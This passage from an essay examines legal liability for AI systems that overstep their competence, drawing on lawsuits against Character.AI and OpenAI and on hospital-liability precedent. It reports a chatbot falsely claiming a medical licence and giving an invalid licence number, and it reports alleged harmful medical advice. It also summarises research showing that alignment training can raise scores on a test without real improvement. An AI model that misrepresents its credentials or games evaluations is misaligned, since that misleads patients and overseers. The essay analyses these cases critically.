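| Developer | Yes | Money and reputation | Can retrain, restrict or withdraw the model for everyone |
| Deployer | Yes, for its own use | Money, patients' or customers' trust, perhaps a licence | Can restrict inputs or stop using the model |

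A court's judgment against a developer does not change a deployed model's weights. Low scores during training do change them, but in that case the developer is correcting a fault after it occurs, and the correction works even if the model has no representation of a future penalty. A deployer could add a warning about penalties to the model's instructions, but should test whether it improves the model's answers, as with any other instruction.

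The developer has the most power to fix the system but may not know that a hospital has started using it on children. The hospital knows, or could easily find out. Penalising only one of them therefore leaves the other with no reason to solve its part of the problem.

The penalty also has to be large enough to change behaviour. A New York bill would fine chatbot operators up to $15,000 a day, according to the law firm Dechert. A full year of maximum fines would total about $5.5 million, which could close a small company but would hardly affect one worth hundreds of billions. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the expected cost falls to about $550,000.

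### Withdrawing, narrowing and retraining

When a regulator strikes off one radiologist, others may go on making the same mistake. A software fault is present in every copy. If 300 hospitals use the same X-ray reader, each sends it ten films of children a day, and it misreads 40% of them, the hospitals receive 1,200 wrong readings a day. But the developer can correct all 300 copies together, and when one hospital discovers a fault, the other 299 have reason to act immediately.

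The developer could withdraw the reader altogether. This would stop the wrong readings of children's films, but 300 hospitals would also lose the good readings of adults' films at once. Radiologists who had come to rely on the reader might face a backlog like Waymo's in San Francisco. Unless the fault also affects adults' films, the hospitals should instead stop using the reader for children's films and keep using it for adults', just as the High Court stopped Pool from testifying but left him free to treat patients.

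Withdrawing one version of a chatbot doesn't prove that its replacement is safe. In May 2026 the family of Sam Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI over his fatal overdose. They allege that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax and kratom, a herbal drug, on the day he overdosed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports OpenAI's reply that Nelson had used an earlier version that is no longer available, and that the company has continued to strengthen its safeguards. The useful test would be to put Nelson's questions, and many variations on them, to both versions, if OpenAI has kept the old one.

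Retraining is the counterpart of the courses that Moodliar took, and it can fail in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model instead to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

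Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both works are about a model's behaviour, not its competence, but a developer who retrains a model to fix a gap in its competence has the same reason to doubt the result.

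If the developer retrains the X-ray reader on the children's films it got wrong, a good score on those films is weak evidence that it can read others. Someone has to test it on new children's films from other hospitals and machines. The hospital should also repeat the original test on adults, because retraining can damage abilities the model already had. Until both tests are done, children's films stay outside the verified domain.

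### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

American states have begun to apply the penalties for unlicensed practice to chatbots. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a site with more than 20 million monthly users, where people create characters for others to chat with. In 2026 a Pennsylvania investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had already interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

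The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number.

The Pennsylvania Department of State sued on 1 May. Its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) argues that the company practised medicine unlawfully by letting a chatbot character present itself as a licensed doctor. It relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, which allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone. The state wants a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The law firm McDermott calls the suit the first enforcement action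 to accuse a chatbot of practising medicine without a licence, and notes in *Character flaw* that nearly every state has a similar prohibition.

Character Technologies answers that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. As Dechert describes it, the argument is that users who know they are reading fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would be a strong reply to a user seeking damages, but it is weaker against a state that does not have to prove any injury. A chatbot that gives a false number when asked directly about its licence also contradicts the disclaimer at the edge of the screen.

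A lawyer quoted by TechTarget expected the company to cite Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That protection may not apply, because although a user created Emilie, the company's model generated the answers. No ruling had been reported by early December.

*AI chatbots medical claims draw regulatory scrutiny* (Cooley, 2026), another law firm's analysis, argues that the state has little to prove, since merely claiming to be authorised may be enough to break the law. This makes the case easier to win, but winning would do little about overreach, because the company could comply by stopping its characters from claiming licences, even if they went on giving the same advice about depression. Cooley recommends that companies use the model and content filters to limit what their systems do in healthcare, instead of relying on disclaimers, which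 may only prove that the companies knew the law.

The lawsuit did not deter other companies at once. About a month after the state filed it, the news organisation Spotlight PA tried similar conversations on other sites, and chatbots on five of them gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). But a month is little time to change a product, and no court had yet penalised anyone. If the same chatbots still give false numbers after a ruling, that will be much better evidence that the penalty does not work.

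### The suits against OpenAI

Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in Illinois in March 2026 over legal advice that ChatGPT had given Graciela Dela Torre, who wanted to reopen a claim she had settled with the insurer. According to the National Law Review, ChatGPT drafted her motion, which a federal court denied. Nippon (2026) alleges that OpenAI practised law without a licence, induced Dela Torre to break the settlement and helped her abuse the courts. Nippon Life is asking for $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an injunction.

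OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs, and that only a person can practise law, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reported that OpenAI also argued Nippon should blame the people who misuse ChatGPT to file bad motions.

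Nippon is suing the company, which decided what the tool would answer. The argument that a tool cannot practise law is right in that nobody can fine or disbar software, but it doesn't address the company's role. Blaming the user is more persuasive here than in most cases because Dela Torre chose to file the motion and a judge could reject it, whereas a patient who follows bad medical advice at home has no similar check.

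Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, made that kind of claim in July. His lawyers set out his allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026). When he asked ChatGPT about numbness in his thigh in October 2024, it advised him to consult a healthcare provider. As his conversations grew longer and more personal, it gave this advice less often and began to offer treatment plans. In 2025 he described dizzy spells, and it encouraged him to rest in a recliner and move little. Hours before a blood clot nearly killed him, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and it told him this was probably not dangerous. His doctors thought his immobility had likely brought on the clot.

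If this account is right, the system may have behaved well on short, general questions and badly in long conversations with a worried person. A developer that tested it only on short, general questions would have missed the problem.

The complaint uses California's licensing law to support a claim of negligence. Under the state's rules of evidence, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if

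- it broke a law;
- this caused the injury;
- the law exists to prevent that kind of injury;
- the injured person is someone the law is meant to protect.

Winters's lawyers say that OpenAI broke both the ban on unlicensed medicine and a newer law against AI systems that imply a licensed person is giving the advice. If a court accepts this, OpenAI would have to prove that it took proper care. The case would then depend on what the company did to make its advice safe, which is closer to a question of competence than whether software can hold a licence. Good test results on conversations like Winters's would probably help OpenAI.

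OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reported that Winters is seeking damages and a halt to OpenAI's ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. The halt would protect other users more than damages would, but it doesn't quite fit the facts, because Winters had used the general chatbot months before ChatGPT Health existed.

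Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI in June under consumer protection law, alleging that its marketing led people to think ChatGPT could diagnose illnesses. In another case, a man alleges that the chatbot's unlicensed advice led to a mental health crisis (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026). All of these claims are still allegations, and by early December no ruling had been reported on whether a chatbot's developer can practise a profession without a licence. Free-speech objections may follow, although a federal appeals court has upheld New Jersey's licence requirement for out-of-state telehealth doctors without applying the strictest test (Law360, *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*).

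Licensing law is a blunt penalty for overreach because, like the state bans on AI therapy, it treats tested and untested systems alike.

### Hospitals that choose the wrong doctor

American courts also hold hospitals responsible for the doctors they choose, and competence does matter under that rule. In 1975 Lester Salinsky operated on James Johnson's hip at Misericordia Community Hospital in Milwaukee and damaged a nerve and an artery, leaving Johnson's thigh partly paralysed. Salinsky had stated on his application that no hospital had ever restricted his privileges. Other hospitals had denied or restricted them, but Misericordia never checked.

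In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict that assigned 80% of the blame to the hospital. The court held that a hospital must take reasonable care in choosing its doctors, and is responsible for what it would have learned by checking.

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) describes an argument that applies such rulings to developers who build human experts' knowledge into software. They could be liable for choosing experts who lack competence in the subject, or for failing to warn users that the competence does not extend to other subjects. The comparison fits deployers even better, because a deployer, like a hospital, decides who or what will treat a particular patient.

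Suppose a hospital uses its X-ray reader on a child and the reader misses pneumonia. Under the Misericordia rule, a court would ask what a reasonable check would have revealed. If the developer's test report covered only adults, the hospital would be liable for using the reader on a child without testing it first. If the developer had reported good results on children that it never obtained, it should bear most of the blame, though the hospital might still have to explain why it ignored months of complaints from its radiologists.

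This rule places the penalty on someone who can foresee it and prevent the harm. It also gives hospitals a reason to refuse software without a proper test report, which would put pressure on developers who will never meet the patients. Hospitals would have much less reason to refuse such software if a contract made the developer pay for every error, whatever the hospital did.

The main difficulty is that checking software takes more skill than checking a surgeon. Misericordia could have phoned the other hospitals, but a small clinic may have nobody who can judge a developer's statistics. A clinic that risks ruin over every mistake may give up a useful tool, as some doctors gave up court work. Courts could reduce that risk by treating a hospital as careful if it monitored the system's results and kept the system within the range that an independent tester had verified. The hospital would then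 have to defend its choice only when it sent the system a case outside that range.
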